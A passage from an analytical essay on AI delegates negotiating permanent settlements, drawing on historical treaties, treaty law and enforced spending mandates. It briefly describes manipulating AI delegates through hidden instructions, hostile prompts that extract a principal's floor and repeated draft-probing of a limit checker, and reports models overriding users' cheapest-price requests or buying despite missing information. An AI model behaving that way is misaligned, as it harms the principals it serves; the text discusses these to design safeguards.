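Sharp and colleagues also describe how AI could narrow the gap. Poorer groups have often had no skilled negotiator, and a cheap delegate might give them advice that only rich groups could afford before. If the benefits of a more expensive model level off, an ordinary one might be good enough. A poor group could then lose a little to richer groups' delegates and still do much better than it would have without AI. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) similarly notes that it is an open question whether inequality between delegates would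 be worse than the forms of inequality people already face.

Honesty could also put a delegate at a disadvantage. In PieArena, models that lied more took only a slightly larger share, so an honest delegate might lose little in a single division. But lying might help more in a bargain over values, because nobody can check most of the claims made in it.

A capable delegate can also be too accommodating. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to top models from other companies, while Google's top model kept 48% as a seller. The Qwen model was otherwise highly capable, so a principal that chose it for its general ability could have got a poor deal. A group that valued kindness might even prefer an accommodating delegate, because its manner would seem to reflect the group's values.

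Some values would put a group at a disadvantage even if it had an excellent delegate. Suppose that if two groups fail to agree, they enter a race with a 40% chance of catastrophe, which leaves everyone with nothing. Otherwise, each group is equally likely to win. One group cares only about its own victory, which it values at 100. The other values its own victory at 100 too, but it values its rival's victory at 60 because it cares about the people who would live in that world.

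The selfish group values the race at 30 and surrender at 0, so it would rather race. The kinder group values the race at 48 and surrender at 60, so it would rather give up everything than race, and its reservation point is effectively zero. With equally skilled delegates, Nash's formula gives the kinder group 20% of the resources. If both groups had cared only about their own victory, each would have received 50%.

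The kinder group would value this settlement at 68 out of 100, even though its share is only 20%, because it sees some good in what its rival does with the other 80%. But its willingness to concede depends on what it believes about the rival. The rival could exaggerate how well it would treat people, and a delegate that believed the exaggeration would have even less reason to hold out.

### Why the disadvantage might not last

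A principal can replace a weak delegate, which should stop further losses. If a group starts with half of the resources, loses 2% of its holdings in each of ten rounds, and then finds a delegate as good as its rival's, its share stays at about 41%. To win back what it lost, the group would need a delegate better than its rival's. The group also has to notice that it needs a new delegate, and most of the people with weaker delegates in Project Deal did not.

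Changing a delegate's instructions may be enough in some cases. In the supply-chain experiment, the prompts told each AI how much value a deal would lose with each round of delay. The researchers also varied other factors, but these settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the surplus split that all the factors together explained. A principal could therefore make its delegate act more patient than the principal is, without directly giving anything up. However, both sides in the experiment knew each other's settings. A real counterparty might doubt the claimed patience or make its own delegate more patient in response, and two very patient delegates could take much longer to agree. If the bargain is permanent, any such changes must be made before signing.

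A good outside option limits how much a party can lose in a bargain. In the 100-unit example, suppose a third group offers A a deal worth 45 units. A's delegate then has no reason to accept less than 45 from B, however well B bargains. But groups dividing the long-term future may have no third party to turn to, in which case each could fall back only on what it could defend by itself.

Differences between delegates could shrink as AI improves, which would limit the weaker side's losses. Suppose the weaker side starts with half of the total, loses 2% of its holdings in the first round, and the rate of loss then falls by 5% each round. Its share would level off at about 33% instead of approaching zero. If the delegates converged faster, with the rate of loss falling by 20% each round, its share would level off at about 45%.

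The supply-chain results only partly support that expectation, because the most capable models had converged on rejecting contracts that lost money but not on how to divide the gains. When both sides used the same model, buyers received an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Among Alibaba's models, the buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91%.

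Those figures also complicate the idea of giving everyone equal delegates. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions proposals to provide a baseline service to everyone and to use credentials so that delegates meet only others of similar ability, though it doubts that a solution will come easily. For a single treaty, the parties could agree to use the same model. But talks between two copies of the same model can still favour one role, and in a bargain over values it may be hard to predict which. Swapping roles and repeating the talks in simulation before anyone signed would help to reveal the bias.

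## What happened when the weaker negotiator signed for good

People have signed permanent treaties at a disadvantage for centuries, though nobody has yet signed one that AI systems negotiated. Some signers could not read the text that the other side later relied on, and some had no realistic way to refuse. Many of their descendants have tried to recover what the signers lost, and those attempts are some evidence of how permanent such terms are.

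The Treaty of Tordesillas (1494) is probably the closest precedent for dividing the galaxies before anyone has visited them. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had agreed to split the non-Christian world along a line in the Atlantic. Neither had a map of what lay beyond it, and Columbus believed he had reached Asia. Portugal's side turned out to include eastern Brazil, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. The people who already lived there had no part in the talks. The two crowns abandoned the line in 1750, after Portuguese settlers had moved far past it, but returned nothing to the original inhabitants.

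Spain and Portugal were about equally ignorant, so neither could take much advantage of the other. The danger is greater when only one side understands the text.

### The two texts of Waitangi

In 1840, about 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand among some 80,000 Māori. Britain wanted sovereignty over the islands but could not easily have taken it by force, so it sent a naval officer, William Hobson, to get the consent of the rangatira, or chiefs. The British drafted a treaty in English, and a missionary and his son translated it into Māori overnight.

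The two texts differ on the most important point, which is how much authority the chiefs gave up. The first article of the English version gives the Crown sovereignty. The Māori version gives it *kāwanatanga*, a word missionaries had formed from "governor" that usually means governorship. The second article of the English version confirms the chiefs' possession of their lands, forests and fisheries, while the Māori version promises them *tino rangatiratanga*, their full authority as chiefs. A chief who knew only the Māori text could reasonably conclude that a governor would manage the settlers while he went on ruling his own people. Wishart (2001), in *Belated Justice*, counts more than 500 chiefs who signed the Māori version and only 39 who signed the English one. The English text was nevertheless the standard version for a long time.

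The Crown at first reserved the sole right to buy Māori land, so sellers had no other buyer. Between 1844 and 1864 it bought almost the entire South Island from the Ngāi Tahu people, about 34.5 million acres, for £14,750, or more than 2,300 acres per pound. It also confiscated over 3 million acres during the wars of the 1860s, though it later returned some. By 2001, only 5–6% of the country remained under the jurisdiction of the Māori Land Court.

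In 1877, New Zealand's chief justice called the treaty legally void. The country created the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims, in 1975, amid large protests and 135 years after the signing. At first the Tribunal could consider only new breaches of the treaty, but since 1985 it has been able to consider breaches dating back to 1840. It can recommend that the government return land as well as pay compensation. Ngāi Tahu reached a settlement worth NZ$170 million in 1998, 134 years after the last of those purchases.

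The finding on sovereignty took even longer, coming 174 years after the treaty. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) summarises it. Britain had entered the talks intending to gain the power to make and enforce law over everyone in New Zealand, but did not explain this to the chiefs. The Tribunal held that the British, who drafted and explained the treaty, had to make that intention absolutely clear. Because Hobson kept silent about it, Britain had not met its own condition of obtaining full and free consent. RNZ (2014), the public broadcaster, reported that the chiefs had agreed on the basis that they and the governor would be equals.

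The Tribunal's finding that Māori did not cede sovereignty is disputed. It reversed the Tribunal's own earlier statements, according to the NZ Herald, and Miller and Greenhalgh (2014), in *Maori didn't hand over sovereignty*, report that a treaty specialist called it factually incorrect. The finding also did not change who governs New Zealand. In the second stage of the same inquiry, the Tribunal recommended a law that would require local authorities to enter partnership agreements with Māori. The government does not have to follow that advice, but Te Ao Māori News, in *Tribunal Crown governance denied Te Raki Māori authority guaranteed by Te Tiriti* (2025), expects the findings to influence ongoing settlement talks.

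### Article 17 of Wuchale

Menelik II of Ethiopia noticed the dangerous clause in his treaty with Italy before he signed it in 1889. According to Giglio's *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli* (1964), the Italian delegate, Count Pietro Antonelli, brought a draft from Rome that would have obliged Menelik to deal with other powers through Italy. Menelik refused, and the two men agreed that he could use the Italian government for this purpose if he wished. The Amharic text recorded their agreement correctly, but Antonelli left the Italian text unchanged because he gave more weight to spoken understandings than to written ones. Article 19 of the *Treaty of Wuchale* nevertheless declared that the two versions agreed perfectly and were equally official.

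Italy used its version to claim Ethiopia as a protectorate. According to Giglio, the Italian government had originally wanted only to act as Menelik's "postman", and had authorised Antonelli to change the article or drop it. The difference between the versions may therefore have begun as carelessness, but a counterparty can exploit a mistake in a text even if nobody planned it.

*The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty* describes how Menelik rejected Italy's protection, diplomacy failed, and the Ethiopian army defeated the Italians at Adwa in March 1896. The peace treaty that October annulled the Treaty of Wuchale and recognised Ethiopia's independence, although Italy kept its colony of Eritrea, as Zantana's *Treaty of Addis Ababa* notes. Getting rid of the clause took Ethiopia seven years and a war that killed thousands on each side.

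In 1902, Menelik signed an agreement with Britain and Italy in three languages, which stated that the versions were identical and all official (Edward VII, Menelik II et al., 1902). Article 19 of the 1889 treaty contained almost the same assurance. Such a clause protects a party only if someone loyal to that party has compared the versions.

An AI system could now compare two translations in seconds, so this mistake may become rare. But if AI systems enforce a treaty, it could again have two versions, the text people read and the code or training that determines what the enforcers do.

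### Six hundred agreements with Native nations

Menelik could go to war over a bad clause. Native nations in the United States could at first do the same. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains explains early treaties as a practical alternative to conquest for colonisers who could not defeat these nations. After 1812 the balance of population shifted, and treaties became a way to acquire land.

Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, used text analysis to measure how the terms changed. He digitised almost 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 and calculated how similar their language was. The agreements differed mainly along a single dimension, how harshly they took land and resources. He used typical examples from the historical record to help place the agreements on a scale from mild to harsh, then looked at when the average harshness changed.

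Spirling wanted to know whether a reform in 1871 had made a difference. Congress took away the president's power to negotiate treaties with the tribes, which gave the House of Representatives more say over later agreements. He found that the reform had little effect. The terms had already become harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes grew weaker. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), a summary of this work, he concludes that specific institutions make little difference to the weaker party when the other side has overwhelming power.

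That is discouraging for anyone who hopes procedures can protect a weak negotiator. But the 1871 reform changed only how the stronger side approved its deals. It did not give the tribes better lawyers, a veto or an independent court, so Spirling's result is little evidence of whether those would have helped. His scale also measures only the wording of the agreements, so it leaves out broken promises.

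The tribes' alternatives to a deal got worse as settlers moved in. Wishart describes a buyer's market in which Native Americans had lost their traditional means of support and had to sell land to survive. As in Fearon's model, each concession could weaken them in the next negotiation, because it brought settlers closer to the land that remained. The Indian Claims Commission's *Final Report* counts 370 treaties, through which the tribes gave up nearly two billion acres for an alleged $800 million, or about 40 cents an acre, and kept 140 million acres.

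The stronger side could find even harsh terms too generous. In 1851 and 1852, more than 100 Native nations in California signed 18 treaties that would have left them with about 8.5 million acres. The US Senate refused to ratify the treaties and kept them secret for over 50 years, and the nations lost the land they had expected to keep.

The tribes also had trouble getting into court. In 1863, Congress shut them out of the Court of Claims, which heard cases against the federal government, and from 1881 a tribe could sue there only if Congress passed a special act for it. By 1946, the tribes had filed about 200 claims and won fewer than 30. Congress then created the Indian Claims Commission, which could consider fraud, duress, and payments so low that they would "shock the conscience". Tribes could even claim that the government had failed to deal with them fairly and honourably, but their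 lawyers rarely did, according to Wishart, because American law had no precedents for such a claim.

The Indian Claims Commission could award only money. It made 342 awards totalling about $818 million, according to the encyclopedia entry *Indian Claims Commission*, and the government deducted the cost of some past services. The total is close to what the United States had supposedly paid for the land, but it came about a century later. Claims based on aboriginal title, which rests on long occupation, could not earn interest, as PRRAC, a US research group on poverty and race, explains. At 3% a year, a dollar owed in 1850 would have grown to about $35 by 1970, but a tribe with such a claim would have received only the original dollar.

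Lurie (1978) calls the commission a disappointment to the claimants and its settlements parsimonious. An award also ended a claim for good, so the remedy was itself a permanent bargain. High Country News' *Can money buy happiness* reports that the Sioux, who want the Black Hills back, and the Western Shoshone were still refusing the money.

### The alleged bugging of Timor-Leste's cabinet

The dispute between Timor-Leste and Australia is more like a modern commercial negotiation. The two countries were at peace, both had lawyers, and they were bargaining over gas fields in the sea between them. Timor-Leste signed its first treaty with Australia on 20 May 2002, the day it regained independence after a long Indonesian occupation.

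The *Report and Recommendations of the Compulsory Conciliation Commission between Timor-Leste and Australia* (2018) describes two treaties between the countries. The first gave Timor-Leste 90% of the revenue from a jointly managed area of seabed, but it placed only 20.1% of Greater Sunrise, the largest known gas resource, inside that area and attributed the rest to Australia. Timor-Leste's share of Greater Sunrise was therefore about 18%. The second treaty, signed in 2006, raised that share to 50%, but it also extended the first treaty for 50 years and barred the two countries from settling a permanent boundary in the meantime.

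Timor-Leste later accused Australia of bugging the Timorese cabinet offices in 2004, during the negotiations, under cover of an aid project to renovate the building. Australia has neither confirmed nor denied this. If the accusation is true, Australia's delegates may have known the worst terms Timor-Leste would accept.

In 2013, Timor-Leste began an arbitration to challenge the validity of the 2006 treaty. That December, Australian officials seized documents from the Canberra office of one of its legal advisers. Timor-Leste took the seizure to the International Court of Justice and dropped that case in 2015, after Australia agreed to return the documents. It withdrew the arbitration in 2017 as part of a package of measures that allowed boundary talks to proceed. No tribunal decided whether the alleged bugging had made the treaty invalid.

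Timor-Leste made more progress with a procedure that nobody had used before. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows one country to force another into conciliation over a maritime boundary, although neither has to accept the outcome. Australia objected that the conciliation commission had no authority to hear the dispute, but the commission rejected the objection. It then met the two sides mostly separately and let each decide what the commission could tell the other. The commission believed its most important discussions could not have happened with both sides present. Forethought proposes a similar neutral mediator for AI delegates.

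The two governments reached agreement in August 2017 and signed a treaty at the United Nations on 6 March 2018 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2018). The treaty set a permanent boundary and gave Timor-Leste 70% of the revenue from Greater Sunrise if the gas goes by pipeline to Timor-Leste, or 80% if it goes to Australia. In *When Crocodiles and Kangaroos Dance Together, Anything is Possible*, Bankes calls the conciliation exceptionally successful.

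Timor-Leste replaced the 2006 terms after 12 years. Nobody had begun extracting gas from Greater Sunrise, which helped because a larger share of the field was still worth having. Meanwhile, Australia had authorised production from three other fields just outside the shared area, and the 2018 treaty ruled out compensation for past production.

Nobody knows how much, if any, of the gap between 50% and 70–80% was due to the bugging, because nobody knows what Timor-Leste would have obtained if its discussions had certainly been private. The 2006 treaty greatly improved its share of Greater Sunrise, and it was in a weak position for other reasons. Even in 2016, its petroleum fund paid for 82% of the government budget, and a country that depends so heavily on one resource cannot easily hold out for a better deal.

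### What treaty law can undo

Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which countries adopted in 1969, a state can escape a treaty if something went seriously wrong with its consent. Five articles cover the main problems:

| Article | Problem | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Error | It relied on a mistaken fact that was essential to its consent, did not contribute to the mistake, and had no warning of it |
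| 49 | Fraud | Another negotiating state's fraud led it to sign |
| 50 | Corruption | Another negotiating state corrupted its delegate, directly or indirectly |
| 51 | Coercion of a delegate | Acts or threats against its delegate produced the consent |
| 52 | Coercion of a state | The treaty resulted from a threat or use of force that violated the UN Charter |

The last two are the strongest. A treaty that one state forces on another has no legal effect, and neither does consent that someone gets by threatening a delegate. A state that discovers error, fraud or corruption has to object. If it accepts the treaty after learning the facts, or simply carries on as if the treaty were valid, it may lose the right to challenge it. (Article 47 deals separately with delegates who exceed their authority.)

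A successful challenge makes the treaty void, and each side can require the other to restore the earlier position "as far as possible". That limit is significant because neither side can put extracted gas back under the seabed.

The Convention does not apply to treaties older than itself, so it cannot help the signatories of Waitangi or Wuchale. When a treaty's official texts conflict and ordinary interpretation does not resolve the difference, the Convention adopts the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. That rule might have helped Menelik in court, if Italy had agreed to go. It would be harder to apply to Waitangi, where one text transfers sovereignty and the other does not.

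None of these articles helps a state that simply made a bad bargain. Economic pressure does not invalidate a treaty. Some countries wanted it to, but the conference that adopted the Convention only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. The Indian Claims Commission had broader powers in this respect, since it could compensate a tribe that had been paid an outrageously low price. The Convention also does not protect a country from a delegate who signs a bad treaty to serve his own interests, as many Panamanians believed had happened with the canal treaty of 1903.

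Article 62 sometimes lets a state leave a treaty because circumstances have changed in a fundamental way that nobody foresaw, but it excludes treaties that establish a boundary. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the rules, feared that reopening borders would cause dangerous conflicts. Almost every border comes from circumstances that no longer exist, so without the exception many countries could find a reason to reclaim territory from their neighbours. Unlike a fixed-term lease, a boundary has no end date and lasts until both sides agree to move it.

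An agreement dividing galaxies would be a boundary treaty. If its parties copied Article 62, a group that discovered its share was nearly worthless could not reopen the division on that ground. It could still object to a boundary the other side obtained by fraud, because Article 62's boundary exception covers only claims of changed circumstances.

It is unclear how these rules would treat a manipulated AI delegate. Bribing an engineer to alter the delegate looks much like corruption, and a message with hidden instructions might count as fraud. But rehearsing thousands of times against a copy of a public model would probably count as neither, because negotiators are allowed to prepare. Having a better model, the best-documented advantage over an AI delegate, would give the loser no grounds for a challenge. The Convention also covers only treaties between states, while the parties to a value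 bargain might include religious movements, companies or groups of AI systems.

### How much depended on skill

Force or economic power mattered in all four cases, so none of them shows the effect of exploitability alone. The cases show how a weaker negotiator can lose, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because historians and courts pay more attention to treaties that went badly.

In 1840, Britain needed Māori chiefs to sign the Treaty of Waitangi and could not easily have forced them to. It got their signatures with a translation that did not reveal what it wanted. A clear translation might have led many chiefs to refuse or demand better terms. But Māori lost most of their land later, through purchases and war, as settlers came to outnumber them. Better negotiating in 1840 would not have stopped the settlers from arriving, though it might have left Māori with a stronger legal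 claim against them.

The American treaties are the least useful evidence of how much negotiating skill matters. Nothing suggests that Native negotiators suddenly became less able in the 1820s, yet the terms got much harsher. Even a brilliant delegate could have saved only part of what a tribe was losing as its alternatives disappeared. As in the earlier example of two groups dividing 100 units, the power a tribe had lost before the talks mattered more than its negotiators' skill.

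The Treaty of Wuchale is the clearest case of a party that was weaker only in negotiation. Ethiopia was strong enough to defeat Italy, and Menelik understood the issue and won the argument during the negotiations. But he did not control the Italian text, so Italy could use the treaty against him. This suggests testing an AI delegate's final document as carefully as its bargaining.

Timor-Leste's case is the most relevant to AI, because the alleged advantage was secret information about how the other side would negotiate. A counterparty with a copy of an AI delegate could have a similar advantage without entering anyone's office. The case doesn't show how much such an advantage is worth.

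The time it took to get a substantial remedy varied enormously:

| Agreement | Years until a substantial remedy | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| Wuchale, 1889 | 7 | Victory in war |
| Timor Sea treaty, 2006 | 12 | Conciliation that Australia could not refuse to join |
| US treaties of the 1820s | About 120 | Act of Congress creating a claims commission |
| Waitangi, 1840 | 135 | Protest, then an act of Parliament creating a tribunal |

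Having a good argument did little to speed up a remedy. The Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi was available from the first day, but it had little effect until New Zealand's politics changed. In every case, the remedy depended on something outside the original agreement, such as an army, a sympathetic legislature or an international convention that both sides had joined. A settlement that AI systems enforced across all reachable space might leave no outside source of remedy, unless the parties had created an independent court with enough power to change the terms.

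Even a bad treaty can help the weaker side later. According to the Indian Claims Commission's history, the United States made treaties because it respected legal forms, and that same respect eventually gave the tribes a basis for their claims. Māori could likewise appeal to promises that Britain had put in writing. Parties to an AI-negotiated settlement could preserve much better evidence, including every message, each delegate's private instructions and working copies of the delegates. Investigators could then rerun the talks a century later with evenly matched delegates and estimate how much one side had lost to exploitation, but that side would still need someone with the power to return what it had lost.

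## Fixed mandates and hard limits

The remedies in those cases were late or partial, which is a good reason to stop a bad agreement before it binds anyone. One way is to set limits before the talks and give something other than the delegate the power to refuse any agreement that breaks them.

In the land sale, the owner could tell her delegate never to accept less than $60,000. This instructed limit works only as long as the delegate obeys it. She could also set an enforced limit by leaving the deed with a lawyer who will not release it for less than $60,000. A buyer who tricks the delegate into agreeing to $40,000 still doesn't get the land, because the delegate cannot transfer it.

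A short program can do the lawyer's job for an AI delegate. It holds the key needed to sign and signs only if the final text is within all of the owner's limits. Forged board minutes would not affect this check, because the program does not take the conversation as input.

### Telling a delegate and stopping it

An AI delegate can fail to follow instructions even when nobody is attacking it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI models access to the profiles and emails of invented users, half of them wealthy and half in financial trouble. The models recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from fixed lists of 200 options. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for those in financial trouble. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

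The models had apparently inferred what each user could afford and given that more weight than the request, and they rarely mentioned the trade-off. Similarly, a delegate that knows its principal could tolerate a small share of the future might settle for one.

Numeric limits worked better than verbal instructions. When the user named a maximum price, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But stating a limit in the instructions doesn't enforce it, and some buyers in Zhu and colleagues' shopping experiment exceeded their budgets.

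An outside check doesn't depend on the model following its instructions. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026), whose company makes such checks, replayed thousands of real attacks on AI payment systems and found a small number of forbidden transfers when the model was the only safeguard, and none when the check was in place.

A program can also check messages during the talks. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, placed such a program between two negotiating models to test each message against the rules before the other side saw it. This made the results more consistent for both models they tested. But a fixed format for offers and replies alone raised the agreement rate to 100%, from about 97% for one model and 93% for the other, so the check had few failed talks to prevent. A third task, in which three parties had to divide something fairly, is the closest to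 a bargain over values, but it produced no usable results.

### Spending limits that software already enforces

Companies are already building enforced limits for AI shoppers. In April 2026, Google gave its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for payments that an AI makes on someone's behalf, to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its login standards (Nawrocki, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, 2026). Google released version 0.2 at the same time, which added support for purchases that an AI makes while the user is away, according to the FIDO Alliance. Version 0.2 was still the documented version on 20 November 2026, according to *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on mistaken payments by AI. Two FIDO working groups are continuing to standardise the protocol, according to AP2's website.

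The user starts by approving an "open mandate", a signed list of conditions. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that these can include a budget and the allowed means of payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the user to approve the mandate on a screen that no language model controls. The mandate names the AI's cryptographic key so that another AI can't use the mandate, and it should expire as soon as the task allows.

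When the AI has found something to buy, it signs a "closed mandate" for that one purchase. The merchant checks that the purchase meets the user's conditions, and the firm that supplies the payment credentials checks the payment. Even if a language model runs the rest of their business, both must do these checks with deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. If a condition fails, they must refuse. The specification treats the AI as a potential attacker.

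Two features of this design would be useful in larger bargains. Each checker sees only the conditions it needs, so the seller doesn't have to learn the buyer's budget. A mandate can also limit total spending and the number of purchases, as well as the price of each one. If a group's mandate let its delegate give up 2% of the group's holdings in any single deal, the delegate could lose about half of them over 35 deals. A total limit of 10% would stop it after five.

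AP2 depends on merchants and payment firms that control the goods and the money and have agreed to refuse bad purchases. A group bargaining over star systems would need an equivalent, such as a signing key that its delegate can't reach and a counterparty that accepts no other signature. Whoever held that key would be an obvious target for bribes.

### Why tied hands can help

Limits can also improve the terms of a deal. In "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956), Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator who cannot concede may do better than one who can. He imagined a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and who forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the $20,000 it is worth to him, so the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

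The landowner could do the same. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $100,000, but knows that the lawyer won't release the deed for less than $85,000 and that nobody can change the lawyer's orders. The buyer then does best to pay $85,000. The skill of the landowner's delegate hardly matters, because it can't accept less. This is probably the best argument for giving an exploitable delegate a fixed mandate.

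For this to work, the other side must know about the limit and believe it will hold. A diplomat who claims her government will never accept less may be bluffing. With an AI delegate, the principal could let the other side inspect the program that enforces the limit.

An enforced limit might also counter the salami tactics in Fearon's model. If a program blocked all concessions beyond a fixed total, the threat to refuse the next demand would be credible.

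Economists call using a delegate to commit oneself in this way strategic delegation. In "Observable Contracts" (1991), Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai studied principals who each hire a delegate under a contract that everyone can see, such as one that pays the delegate only if the principal gets at least a target amount. They showed that such contracts can support efficient outcomes that the principals could not reach by playing the game themselves, including cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

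In the land sale, contracts that each required a gain of $20,000 would lead to a price of $80,000. But contracts that required a gain of $35,000 for the buyer and $5,000 for the owner would be just as compatible, so each side wants to publish a demanding contract before the other does. In the same year, Michael Katz showed that contracts lose much of their power as commitments if the other side can't see them.

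### A floor far below the likely price

A floor at the reservation point, the natural place for a limit, protects little when the bargaining zone is wide. In the US–China example, a delegate could still sign for 101 units when an even share was 5,000.

A higher floor protects more but loses some deals. Suppose the landowner knows only that the buyer's maximum is equally likely to be anywhere between $60,000 and $100,000. Her delegate is so weak that the buyer always gets the lowest price the mandate allows. With a floor of *f* thousand dollars, her average gain in thousands is

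$$(f-60)\times\frac{100-f}{40}$$

where the first part is her gain from a sale and the second is the chance that the buyer can afford the floor.

| Floor | Chance of a sale | Gain from a sale | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 100% | $0 | $0 |
| $70,000 | 75% | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| $80,000 | 50% | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| $90,000 | 25% | $30,000 | $7,500 |

With a floor of $80,000, this hopeless delegate earns as much on average as a good one that always splits the surplus evenly. But half of the possible sales never happen, and the two sides' average combined gain falls from $20,000 to $15,000.

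A landowner who can wait for another buyer might accept losing half of the possible deals, but that would be a terrible risk for a group whose alternative is a war or a race for control of the future. The groups with the most to fear from failed talks therefore have to set lower floors, which leave them more exposed to exploitation. Good information about the other side helps, because a high floor doesn't put the deal at risk if the other side is certain to accept it.

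Even a well-placed floor protects only the terms it is set on. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated online marketplaces in which exactly one product met all of the user's fixed requirements and best fit their preferences. AI shoppers bought that product 78.6% of the time when the sites presented everything neutrally, but 17.3% of the time when the sites used sponsored placements, late fees and other common sales tactics.

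In the largest marketplace, GPT-5.6-Sol found the best product in 90% of neutral trials and in none of the 50 trials with the sales tactics. In each of those 50, it stopped at the first of 88 pages of results and bought something that met the fixed requirements, so an outside check on those requirements would have approved every purchase.

Li and colleagues raised the success rate from zero to 80% by making the same model identify the user's objective before shopping and verify its choice before paying. A mandate could require similar steps, for example by barring the delegate from accepting any text until it has compared a certain number of alternatives. A simple program could confirm that the delegate took those steps, but not how well.

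### When the other side finds the floor

The Washington Naval Conference opened in November 1921 with an American proposal to limit battleships. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, wanted to limit Japan to 60% of the tonnage of the United States or Britain. Japan's delegates asked for 70%. American codebreakers led by Herbert Yardley were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. On 28 November, Tokyo told its delegates to fall back to 65% if they had to, and then to 60% in return for limits on fortifications in the Pacific.

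Hughes could now wait, and Japan accepted 60% in December. The treaty of February 1922 allowed Japan 315,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, compared with 525,000 each for the United States and Britain. At 70%, Japan would have had 367,500 tons. The difference is about one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

The telegrams may not have changed the result. Hughes had announced his figure in public on the first day and might have held out anyway, and Japan got the limits on fortifications that it wanted. Still, its delegates stayed within their mandate and ended up with the lowest ratio it allowed.

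In Erdogan and colleagues' experiments with AI traders, the order of offers helped determine whether a known floor became the price. In the shortest version, one side named a price and the other could only accept or refuse. When two copies of GPT-5.1 knew only that a profitable deal existed, sellers took 68.8% of the surplus in completed deals if they made the offer and 27.4% if they received it. When both copies knew each other's exact limits, those shares were 97.3% and 0.4%. In the land sale, 0.4% of the surplus would mean a price of about $60,200.

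Longer talks usually made the split more even. With six messages and the limits still known, GPT-5.1 sellers got 74.5% if they went first and 32.6% if they went second. The order mattered much more for Grok 4.7, whose sellers got 98.7% if they went first and 17.4% if they went second.

Knowing the other side's limit helped sellers mainly when they also made the offer. In the two-message talks, sellers who alone had exact information gained when they made the offer, for all ten models. When the buyer made the offer, the informed sellers did no better, or did worse, for nine of the ten. A group's secret floor is therefore most dangerous when known to a counterparty that can also make a credible final offer. A counterparty could gain both advantages by discovering the floor and then binding itself to an offer just above it.

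An enforced limit is easier to keep secret than one given as an instruction, because the delegate doesn't need to know the number. A delegate that has never learned its principal's reservation point can't reveal it to a friendly seller or in response to a hostile prompt.

The program that enforces the limit could still leak it. If a manipulated delegate can test draft after draft without signing any, it can halve the range of possible floors each time. Six tests would locate a floor between $60,000 and $100,000 to the nearest thousand. The principal could prevent this by letting the delegate submit only one or two drafts.

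### A secret limit may not count

International law gives states a reason to disclose their negotiators' limits. Under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a representative agrees to a treaty despite a specific restriction on his authority, his state can't use the breach to invalidate its consent unless it told the other negotiating states about the restriction before he gave that consent. The rule protects those states from restrictions they didn't know about.

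If a delegate with the power to sign breaks a secret limit, the treaty still binds its principal, but disclosing the limit lets the other side know how far to push.

A government might avoid this by disclosing that a restriction exists but not the limit itself. It could notify the other states that its delegate's signature does not bind it without a second signature from a particular program, and keep that program's limits secret. Article 47 was not written with such programs in mind, so a cautious government would get the other states to accept the arrangement in writing before the talks began.

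The principal could also publish a floor well above its true reservation point. That would satisfy Article 47 and gain the advantage Schelling described, though the principal would lose some deals. It must then hold to the published floor even when it would privately accept less. If it gives way once, the counterparty has no reason to believe the next floor it publishes.

### Terms nobody thought of

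A program can block only what its developers have defined, and those definitions have to be narrow. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed AI mandates, the principal marks each type of action as automatic, forbidden, or subject to human confirmation, and can add quotas. The mandate's conditions can use only a few kinds of test, such as whether a number falls within a range or a name appears on a list.

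"Give up no more than 10% of the galaxies" can be written as a hard limit, but "allow nothing cruel" cannot. A group that cares about animal suffering could forbid factory farms on every planet and forget to mention simulated animals. The deep ecologists in Tomasik's example could insist on keeping 40% of all wild land, and the welfarists could meet that condition by leaving them only deserts and ice.

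A mandate could instead forbid everything it doesn't list, as a payment system does when it allows transfers only to approved recipients. That would block many harmful terms that nobody foresaw. But it would also block packages that nobody thought of before the talks, and much of the surplus in a value bargain may come from those.

The principal could state its values in ordinary language and have a model interpret them, but the limit would then depend on a model's judgement again. Word order can affect that judgement. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a user wanted, for example, a laptop that was both light and long-lasting, and gave neither quality priority. In 86 of 100 trials across several types of product, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the product that was best on the first quality mentioned, among those it had looked at. A group that asked its delegate to protect wilderness and prevent suffering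 might get a different settlement if it listed those goals in the other order.

Models also commit themselves when they should stop and ask. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) compared 16 models with 15 people who judged how far an AI should be allowed to go in shopping and hotel booking. The models sometimes bought products even after reporting that information the user cared about was missing.

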